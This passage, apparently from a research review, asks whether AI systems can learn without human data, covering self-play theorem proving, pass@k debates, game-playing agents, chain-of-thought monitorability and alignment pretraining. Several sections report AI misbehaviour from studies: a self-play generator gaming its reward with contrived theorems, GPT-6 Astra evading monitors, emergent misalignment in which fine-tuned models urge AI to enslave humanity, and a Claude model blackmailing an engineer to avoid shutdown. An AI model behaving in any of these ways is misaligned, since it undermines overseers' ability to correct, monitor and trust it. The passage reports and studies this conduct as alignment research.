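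When the reward depended only on difficulty, the Conjecturer gradually switched to long, contrived theorems. More than 80 per cent of them had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10 per cent of the targets. The Solver could prove many of these theorems, but practising on them did little to help it prove the targets.

To fix this, the Conjecturer is given an unsolved target and writes an easier, related theorem. A *Guide*, another copy of the starting model, then scores the theorem for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward is this score multiplied by a difficulty score, so a low score on either keeps the reward low.

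Bailey and colleagues use the trend of each run to estimate the share of targets that the method would eventually solve, which is 67.1 per cent with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it. The Guide's measured benefit of 1.6 points is small, given that they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Showing the Conjecturer the unsolved targets seems to matter more. With neither the targets nor the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, whose estimated limit was about 7 per cent lower than the full method's.

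Self-play can also stall because the Solver's attempts become too similar. With another common training rule, the Solver soon either always proved a given theorem or never did. The Conjecturer received no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did with four attempts per target. But the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes, which makes the result less surprising.

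### Does the training create new abilities?

A higher score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. One way to distinguish these is to give the model many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

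If a model solves a problem on 2 per cent of attempts, the chance that 256 independent attempts all fail is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6 per cent. Its pass@256, the chance that at least one of those attempts succeeds, is therefore about 99 per cent. Training that raises the success rate to 60 per cent makes the first attempt 30 times as likely to succeed, but it can hardly improve pass@256.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to Qwen and Llama models on reasoning about mathematics, code and images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as *k* increased. For code and images, the starting models had already had some post-training. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at *k* = 128.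 In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 if it concentrates on some solutions at the expense of others. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 2 per cent of attempts. After training, it solves seven of them in 60 per cent of attempts and never solves the other three. Pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, rises from 2 to 42 per cent, but pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, falls from 99 to 70 per cent.

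Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On AIME, they found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. The code results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

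By contrast, a Qwen model trained on reasoning from R1, a stronger model, did better than its base model at every number of attempts tested. It apparently learned new methods from R1 and also learned indirectly from the human data used to train R1.

### Evidence from longer training

Some researchers reply that the training runs in these comparisons were too short or too narrow. NVIDIA's ProRL project (2025) argued that prolonged reinforcement learning on varied tasks can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training with a curriculum, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), also from NVIDIA, concludes that imitating a strong teacher works well for smaller models, but that surpassing the teacher requires large-scale reinforcement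 learning with a curriculum. That conclusion is compatible with the findings of Yue and colleagues, since a trained model could surpass its teacher while still solving only problems within its own base model's range.

The Lean experiment offers more direct evidence that practice can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 of the targets unsolved after 4 million attempts across the whole set. Self-play with the Guide solved almost 10 per cent of those after 8 million. The extra attempts may account for some of the difference. But Bailey and colleagues also found that the Solver succeeded on more of the related practice theorems as it approached a solution to a target, as we would expect if the easier theorems helped.

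Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A base model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so in principle it can already produce any proof. If its chance of proving a theorem in one attempt is one in a million, its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is about 0.03 per cent. If practice on easier theorems raises the single-attempt chance to 2 per cent, pass@256 rises to 99 per cent. It seems reasonable to call that a new ability, even though the base model could have produced the proof by chance. The short runs mostly made existing abilities more reliable, but longer runs with suitable intermediate problems can probably do more.

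Reliability is valuable too, because someone who asks for medical advice can't pick the right one out of 256 answers, as a mathematician with a proof checker can.

### Gains from random rewards

Another experiment shows how much results can depend on the base model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned mathematics from them.

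The gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- **Existing habits.** Random rewards should favour and discourage any habit equally often. But the training method limits the size of each update, and this limit might tip the balance towards habits the model already has. For Qwen, one such habit is reasoning in the form of code, which works well on these problems.
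- **Memorised problems.** Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve stored answers more often.
- **General strength.** Some researchers calculate that the limit on updates has too small an effect to explain the gains, and report gains in strong models from other families. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that under random rewards the limit mainly changes how varied the answers are.

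Each of these explanations could be right for different models, and the experiments also used different prompts and settings. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the prompt matters too. A partly trained OLMo 2 model was given random tokens instead of problems, again with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction could bring out useful behaviour that some of the random updates then reinforced.

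A Qwen model's gain on an old test is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything from problems it made itself. The smaller gain with Llama somewhat strengthens the case for *Absolute Zero*. In the multiplication experiment, a program generated the test problems, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gain. But the model already solved 79 per cent of them, and much of its improvement may have been in reliability.

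### Which human inputs remain?

| System | No longer supplied by people | Still supplied by people | Inherited from earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Worked solutions, preferences | Problems with answers or tests, a prompt template | Pretraining text |
| *Absolute Zero* | Worked solutions, problems, answers | Prompts for each type of problem | Pretraining text, including code |
| Language Self-Play | Instructions, example responses | Prompts, seven scoring criteria | Pretraining text, instruction tuning, the reward model's preference data |
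| Self-Questioning | Questions, answers | A prompt for each topic, revised by hand | Pretraining text, instruction tuning |
| Self-play with a Guide | Worked proofs, practice theorems | Target problems, the Guide's instructions | Pretraining text, earlier training on Lean |

Some of the remaining human inputs are small but influential. Bailey and colleagues developed the Guide's instructions by repeatedly reading the generated theorems, identifying their flaws and adding instructions to score such theorems lower. Their taste in mathematics therefore affected every later reward. They also trained the Guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini to teach it the required format, which indirectly added a little more human data.

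Pretraining is much harder to replace. An untrained network would almost never write a valid Python program or a provable theorem, so neither the proposer nor the solver would earn a reward to learn from. Cowsik and colleagues made self-play work from random numbers, but only with a specially designed programming language.

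## When has learning without human data worked in games, and when has it failed?

Games allow an unusually clean test of how much human data helps. Researchers can train one program on records of human play and another on only the rules, then have the two play each other. DeepMind did this with Go, in which two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory.

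### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The first versions of DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against themselves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It has a single network that suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the network's weights started as random numbers. Before each move, the program uses this network to explore 1,600 continuations, and the search usually finds a better move than the network alone would. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the actual winner, which makes the next search stronger.

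| Version | Use of human games | Best-known result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Learned expert moves first | Beat the European champion Fan Hui, 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Learned expert moves first | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Started from human games | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | None | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

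A player with a 200-point Elo lead wins about 75 per cent of games. An earlier version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days, had beaten AlphaGo Lee 100–0.

These matches don't isolate the effect of human data. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than AlphaGo Lee, which Silver and colleagues found added about 1,200 points by itself. AlphaGo Master had the same design as AlphaGo Zero but used handcrafted descriptions of the board. For a cleaner comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network purely to imitate human games. It predicted 54.3 per cent of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0 per cent for the three-day AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of practice. None of these tests, however, included an otherwise identical program that began with human games and then practised for just as long.

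AlphaGo Zero played partly like a human. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do, and it later found several corner sequences that professionals use. It then came to prefer previously unknown variations. Only late in training did it learn about ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn in their first lessons.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. Its program, AlphaZero, played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, which judged positions using rules that people had designed and tuned. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. Against the shogi program Elmo, it won 90 games and lost 8. During training it also rediscovered the 12 most popular human chess openings, which shows that a program can find moves the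 rules favour without seeing a person play.

### Why self-play was enough

Go and chess have exact rules, so a program can work out the result of any move and play many practice games quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. The rules also determine who won, so training doesn't need a reward model, which could have faults for the program to exploit.

Self-play has a further advantage in a *two-player zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's average score when the players use strategies *x* and *y*. Some strategy *x*\* has the best possible worst case:

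$$\min_y u(x^*, y) = \max_x \min_y u(x,y) = v$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the game favors neither player, someone who uses an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose each option with probability one third, which works even against an opponent who knows the plan. A program that reaches such an equilibrium by self-play needs no information about how people play.

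*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show why this reasoning fails in cooperation. In the competitive game, the program plans for a score of 3 and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it plans for 8 and gets 1, because the partner's mistake hurts both of them.

The guarantee isn't always necessary. Self-play has also succeeded in six-player poker, which is highly adversarial but outside the theorem.

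### Which side of the road?

Suppose two drivers meet on a road without markings. Each scores 1 if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and −1 if they crash. An agent learns by driving towards copies of itself, which go left with probability *p*. Going left then scores 2*p* − 1 on average, and going right scores 1 − 2*p*.

If the random starting value of *p* is 0.51, left scores 0.02 and right scores −0.02. Training favours left, which makes left even better, until the agent always goes left. If *p* starts at 0.49, the agent ends up always going right. Two agents trained separately have an even chance of learning opposite habits. If they do, each plays perfectly with its own copies but crashes every time it meets the other. More training can't help, because neither agent makes mistakes in training.

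No strategy for choosing a side is safe with every partner. Always going left fails against someone who goes right, and tossing a coin causes a crash half the time with anyone. A single glance at human traffic would show which side to choose, but no amount of self-play can supply that one bit of human data. With ten independent conventions of this kind, two separately trained agents would agree on all of them in only one of 1,024 cases.

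### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders at the same time, and a player can order a unit to support another player's attack. The support works only if the two orders match exactly, so allies need shared expectations. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to communicate through their moves.

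In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy without data from human games. In a two-player variant on the standard Diplomacy map, DORA averaged 78 per cent against top human players, after a correction for luck. But another program, trained specifically to exploit DORA, beat it 90.5 per cent of the time, which showed that self-play had only approximated an equilibrium even in this variant.

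In seven-player Diplomacy, an equal share of the points is 14.3 per cent. One DORA agent among six copies of SearchBot, a program based on human games, scored 11.0 per cent. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1 per cent, although *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) reports that SearchBot ranked among the top 2 per cent of people on a Diplomacy website. DORA seems to have learned conventions that work well among copies of itself but poorly with other players. Two separate training runs of DORA also produced incompatible agents, with a single agent from one run scoring between 3 and 8 per cent among six from the other.

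It might seem enough to start from human games and then let the agent practise. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found that such an agent drifted away from human play as training continued. In a mixed group of programs it scored 15 per cent, hardly better than DORA's 13. Their own agent, Diplodocus, therefore keeps a penalty for unusual play throughout training:

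$$\tilde{u}(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

Here π is the agent's strategy and τ is a network that imitates human games. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two sets of move probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the other players' behaviour stays fixed, the best strategy chooses each action *a* with a probability proportional to

$$\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

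where *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected score. Suppose people choose order A 90 per cent of the time and order B 10 per cent. If the two are equally good, the agent keeps the same proportions. If B is worth 0.1 more, the agent chooses it 23 per cent of the time when λ is 0.1, and almost always when λ is 0.01. Human games thus decide between equally good conventions, while a small λ still lets the agent drop habits that cost it points. InstructGPT's training used a penalty of the same form to keep the model close to its demonstrations.

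Diplodocus also models other players as staying closer to human habits than it does itself. The researchers tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one program and six humans in each game. The versions ranked first and third of the 43 players with at least five games, with average scores of 27 and 26 per cent. DORA came 32nd with 13 per cent, so its conventions hurt its play without making it helpless. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is large.

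### Overcooked, and a counterexample

Carroll and colleagues tested purely cooperative play in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, and deliver the soup. Agents trained by self-play worked very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a model of a human player. In a typical failure, the person and the agent both go for a plate and leave the pot unfilled, because the agent expects the person to follow the most efficient plan.

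Another agent trained with a partner that imitated people. The researchers had only about 16 recorded human games per kitchen layout for building such imitations, and they set some aside for testing. The agent still did much better with the human model than the self-play agents did. With real people, the advantage was smaller and varied between layouts.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) describes *Fictitious Co-Play*, a method for training an agent to cooperate with people without using human recordings. It first trains a population of self-play agents and saves copies of them at various stages, then trains a new agent to work well with all of them. Because these partners differ in habits and skill, the new agent has to adapt to whichever one it meets. When paired with people, it scored higher than agents trained by ordinary self-play or with a model of human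 play, and people preferred working with it.

In the road example, Fictitious Co-Play would train an agent with some partners who go left and some who go right, so that it learns to watch before choosing. The method shows that self-play fails in cooperation partly because the partners are too alike, which researchers can fix without human data. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) supports this. In one Overcooked kitchen, an agent built around varied conventions scored slightly higher with 25 users than an expert human partner did.

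Simulated training partners must still cover the ways people behave. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wants to make tomato soup in a kitchen where onion soup earns more. The Fictitious Co-Play agent had trained only with partners that tried to score points, so none of them preferred tomato soup. The agent ignores the person's preference and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless.

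This approach probably can't be extended to language. A population of agents trained without human data can include some that drive on the left, some that drive on the right, and others that share a kitchen in many different ways, but it would almost certainly never include one that speaks English.

### Will experience overtake human data?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AlphaZero's success can extend to the real world. Silver was first author of the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers, and Sutton co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They predict that agents will learn mostly from *experience*, the data an agent gets by acting and observing what happens, and that this data will eventually dwarf human data. They concede that earlier game-playing programs never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. They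 also credit human data with the breadth of today's language models, and they don't propose starting from nothing.

Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that can improve a strong model, and that this data doesn't contain undiscovered theorems or technologies. Evidence from Go supports the idea that imitation has a limit. But Silver and Sutton give no measurement for their claim that progress from human data is slowing, and the supply of data for work with people is less limited than they suggest. For example, a model that drafts letters for a client has to know what the client wants, and clients keep producing new evidence of that.

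"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that data from an agent's own experience improves as the agent does, while any fixed method of making synthetic data soon falls behind. Its main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. Formal proof has most of Go's advantages, though, because a computer can check each attempt exactly and with little computation. Even there, the 2026 self-play experiments in Lean went better when the system could see theorems that people wanted proved.

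An AI that advises people gets slower and less certain feedback than one that plays games. If a health assistant had a million users and each reported one outcome a month, it would take about five months to collect as many outcomes as AlphaGo Zero had games in three days. It would also be hard to tell whether the advice caused an outcome, since a user who sleeps better may also have changed jobs. Silver and Sutton accept that real-world experience takes time, and suggest that this could slow AI self-improvement.

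They also want agents to learn continuously over months or years instead of in separate short conversations. This part of their argument best suits work with people. Carroll and colleagues found that the gains in Overcooked came from adapting to the human partner, and an agent that remembers a colleague's habits could adapt much further. The drawback is that an agent learning a convention by trial and error has to make mistakes, and some mistakes are as serious as a crash.

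Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for reasoning. They point out that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain physics in terms of spirits, and that only contact with the world could correct it. This argument is convincing for physics but not for conventions such as driving on the left, which are right only where people follow them and can't be shown to be correct by experiment. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that moving away from human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret.

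Silver and Sutton's hardest premise to defend is that systems should be rewarded for the consequences of their answers, such as exam results for a language tutor, or sleep and resting heart rate for a health assistant. Human raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so they can't reward a good strategy that they underrate. Silver and Sutton are right that someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it. But winning is the whole aim of Go, while an exam mark is only one sign of knowing Spanish, so a tutor rewarded for marks might drill its pupil on past papers.

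Silver and Sutton reply that users could report how satisfied they are, and the system could use these reports to change which measurements count. A small amount of human data would then guide a large amount of independent learning. Such feedback could correct the tutor if the pupil noticed the problem. It would work less well where users like what harms them, as OpenAI found when thumbs-up ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Silver and Sutton say that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

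Silver and Sutton add in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience, but that experience includes people. A user's report that a cake tasted good is experience in their sense, but it is also human data because a person produced it. If agents came to learn mainly from such reports, Silver and Sutton's prediction would come true while people supplied more data than ever.

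## Would a model without human data be readable and share human values?

People can often follow how a language model reached its answer, because it first writes out a chain of thought in English or another human language. They also expect it to recognise cruelty or fraud, because it trained on a lot of text in which people object to both. Nobody has trained a capable language model without human data, so the evidence on readability and values comes from models trained on less human data than usual, or on a different selection of it.

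### Why reasoning in English is readable

Pretraining on human text makes a model write roughly as people do. When it later works through a problem, its words, grammar and usually the order of its steps resemble those of a person explaining a solution.

Reinforcement learning with a verifier scores only the final answer, so it does nothing to keep the steps readable. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 twice, writing "17 times 20 is 340, 17 times 4 is 68, so the total is 408" the first time and "340, 68, 408" the second. Both attempts earn a reward of 1. If the developer also subtracts 0.01 for each word to save computing, the first earns 0.85 and the second 0.97, so training favours the second. A person can still follow it, but the reward would also favour shortening the steps further, even if only the model could then use them. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was a mild case of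 reasoning that worked but was hard to read.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why a model's reasoning can be readable. The first is the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. While a transformer computes a token, information flows only from lower layers to higher ones. A result from the top layers can get back to the bottom only as a written token, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. The second is pretraining, which leaves the model with a strong tendency to use words as people do.

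A transformer that had never trained on human text would still have to write notes to solve hard problems, but the notes could be in any code that worked. This is an inference from Korbak and colleagues' argument, and nobody has tested it on a capable model.

A model can also write its reasoning in perfect English and leave out a step that mattered. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separately measures legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer). Training on human text directly supports only legibility.

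### Agents whose language drifted

In *Deal or No Deal?*, an early experiment in replacing imitation with reward, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small networks on 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person knew what the items were worth to them, but not what they were worth to the other person. The networks then practised against each other for points.

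When Lewis and colleagues updated both networks, the messages moved away from human language, because two agents that learn together only have to understand each other. To limit this, they froze one network as an imitator of people and returned to the human dialogues for every fifth update. The trained network's perplexity on human messages then rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, about a tenth of a bit per token, and the network could still negotiate with people. A modern model starts with far more training in English, so it would probably drift more slowly.

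*ZeroHero* (2026) reports a cruder failure in small language agents. After reinforcement learning on reward alone in the game Crafter, 46 of 64 responses repeated the marker that introduces an action. None did so before this training, and only 2 of 64 did when training also included examples of expert reasoning. The agent trained on reward alone had practised for almost twice as many steps, so the lack of examples may not explain the whole difference. In one environment, the agent trained with examples did worse, solving 83.3 per cent of household tasks, ten percentage points less than the agent trained without them.

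OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes avoid detection in adversarial tests. But Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's alignment tests. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

OpenAI doesn't attribute the decline in monitorability to a smaller role for human data, and other explanations are possible. A more capable model may control its own writing better. According to Fortune (2026), Astra also uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes a token. That would let the model do more reasoning without writing it down, however much human text it had trained on. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies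 taking the technique further.

### The argument that human text is a safeguard

The case for human text as a source of good values has three premises:

1. Human text records human norms.
2. A model trained on the text acquires those norms.
3. Later training preserves them.

If all three premises are true, a developer who removes human text also removes a safeguard. The first premise is plausible because people judge conduct in so much of what they write, including advice columns, court rulings, novels and angry replies. To predict how readers will respond to a cruel remark, a model has to learn something about what people find cruel.

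Human text contains deceit and prejudice along with objections to them, and a model lowers its loss by predicting both. The norms in the text also conflict. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) uses opinion surveys to compare models with different groups of people. One OpenAI model trained on human feedback gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent. If 80 per cent of a group approved of him, such a model would match the majority view but fail to represent the other 20 per cent. Human text contains that disagreement, so the later training seems to have hidden it.

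*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds more broadly that base models predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, and that the gap grew across generations of Qwen models. The average effects were small, at 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. The result supports the idea that pretraining teaches models how people behave. But resembling people is a poor test of whether a model has good values, because people also behave selfishly, and a model that predicts selfishness accurately scores well on this measure.

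### Portraying a villain and becoming one

A model can continue a murderer's monologue without giving murderous advice as an assistant. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this distinction by putting eight pieces of harmful financial advice in a prompt. When the prompt presented them as the model's own earlier answers, 32.4 per cent of the model's scored answers to the test questions were misaligned. When the prompt presented the same text as documents, the figure was 0.7 per cent. Harmful sports advice produced almost the same difference. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show that harmful documents are equally harmless in pretraining.

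Further training can make the assistant itself take on a bad character. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to a Japanese summary, Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, including a recommendation that AI enslave humanity. The original model gave none. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

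The abstract of the earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, describes a control in which the user in the training examples asks for insecure code for a computer security class, and the effect disappears. The programming skill is much the same in both cases, so the difference presumably lies in what the examples imply about the character who writes the code.

Human text seems to supply such characters. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern of internal activity that pushes a model towards misalignment. In pretraining text, quotations from morally questionable characters activate it most strongly. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for similar patterns in four open models. Strengthening a single pattern made up to 62 per cent of a previously aligned model's answers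 misaligned, and steering the other way brought misaligned models back close to normal. They searched a million web documents for text that matched the patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. They did not retrain a model without those stories, so they have not shown that deleting them would prevent the effect.

Attempts to replicate emergent misalignment have had mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models with 13 datasets and found wide variation but no clear relation to size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models in which the rate was well under 1 per cent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that details of the training data, such as response length, can strongly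 affect how quickly a misaligned model appears to recover.

These results make the effect look fragile, but they don't disprove it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that general misbehaviour is a more stable solution for a network than misbehaviour confined to the training task. Earlier training also seems to matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how aligned an answer would be afterwards.

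### Do stories about hostile AI make models hostile?

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models learn harmful patterns from human text. It compared four models that had different training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on unfiltered text, starting from the same checkpoint that O'Brien and colleagues had used in their biology experiment. The second was trained on text with nearly all discussion of AI removed, along with text about sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1 per cent model-written documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

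The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it dilemmas with two possible actions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions used to create the added documents | Questions from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Almost no text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
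| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Existing text about AI led the models to make worse choices, since removing it lowered both figures. However, the filter also removed favourable and neutral text, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from hostile stories. Adding bad examples had little effect. Choosing randomly between two actions would give 50 per cent, so 51 per cent doesn't indicate a general preference for misbehaviour.

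Adding good examples worked far better than removing text. This is partly because models wrote thousands of the added documents about situations like those in the first set of questions. They wrote none for the textbook questions, so the fall from 40 to 6 per cent there is more convincing, although the format and types of dilemma were similar. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model's training data contained very few examples of AI systems in such situations, while the added documents often described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. If so, removing descriptions of bad behaviour from the training data protects less well than including them alongside examples of refusal.

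The added text slightly lowered average scores on seven ability tests, by 2 to 4 points. Tice and colleagues also report that it did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### Does later training preserve values?

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When they instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on unfiltered data. But the model trained with bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one, so later training did not simply preserve the effects of earlier training. The experiment did not include the kind of reinforcement learning used for reasoning models.

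In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partial replication that did include it. Researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good examples, trained another on the same number of tokens of bad ones, and left a third unchanged. All three then went through reasoning training in subjects such as mathematics and programming, with no safety training.

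On the original two-option questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, adding either kind of document gave results at least as good as adding none, and the good examples had no consistent advantage over the bad ones. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may simply make alignment more prominent to the model.

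Reinforcement learning changed scores on the conversation tests more than the added documents did. The scores generally improved, although the rewards were not about safety. This change contradicts the premise that later training preserves earlier values.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why an earlier Claude model sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. It argues that safety training had covered conversations but not tasks with tools, so in those tasks the model fell back on expectations about AI from pretraining, most likely from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI character had a name other than Claude, which supports the general explanation, but the role of science fiction remains a guess.

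Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI characters lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning specifically trained harmless behaviour, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the values would last if the model were rewarded for solving mathematics problems or making a profit.

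OpenAI's and Anthropic's results conflict less than they first appear to. OpenAI found that good examples clearly did better than bad ones on only one conversation test, blackmail. Anthropic's documents also described a whole character and its principles, while OpenAI reused short scenarios about AI choices. In another Anthropic experiment, examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave reduced misalignment only from 22 to 15 per cent, but examples that also discussed the assistant's values reduced it to about 3 per cent.

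Timing may also matter. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples only at the end of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 15.2 per cent with examples only at the end and 13.2 per cent with examples throughout. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a larger advantage for starting early in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). They had a model write short first-person comments based on a constitution and inserted them into about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents, which increased the number of tokens by only 0.55 per cent.

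Models that trained on the comments from the beginning followed the constitution better and chose fewer harmful actions in unfamiliar dilemmas. Models that trained on them only at the end did not make better choices in the dilemmas, but they did become more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). In the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early was about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for one with 3 billion, which had also trained on five times as much text. Filtering out harmful documents instead did not produce the same change in values.

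Models wrote the added documents in these experiments, so the documents contain inherited human data, and people decided which values to promote. A developer can use the same technique to teach values that ordinary text supports only weakly. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), for example, uses a few thousand samples to teach Llama 3.1 8B compassion for animals. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that someone with bad aims could also use the technique.

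### Would a model without human data be less manipulative?

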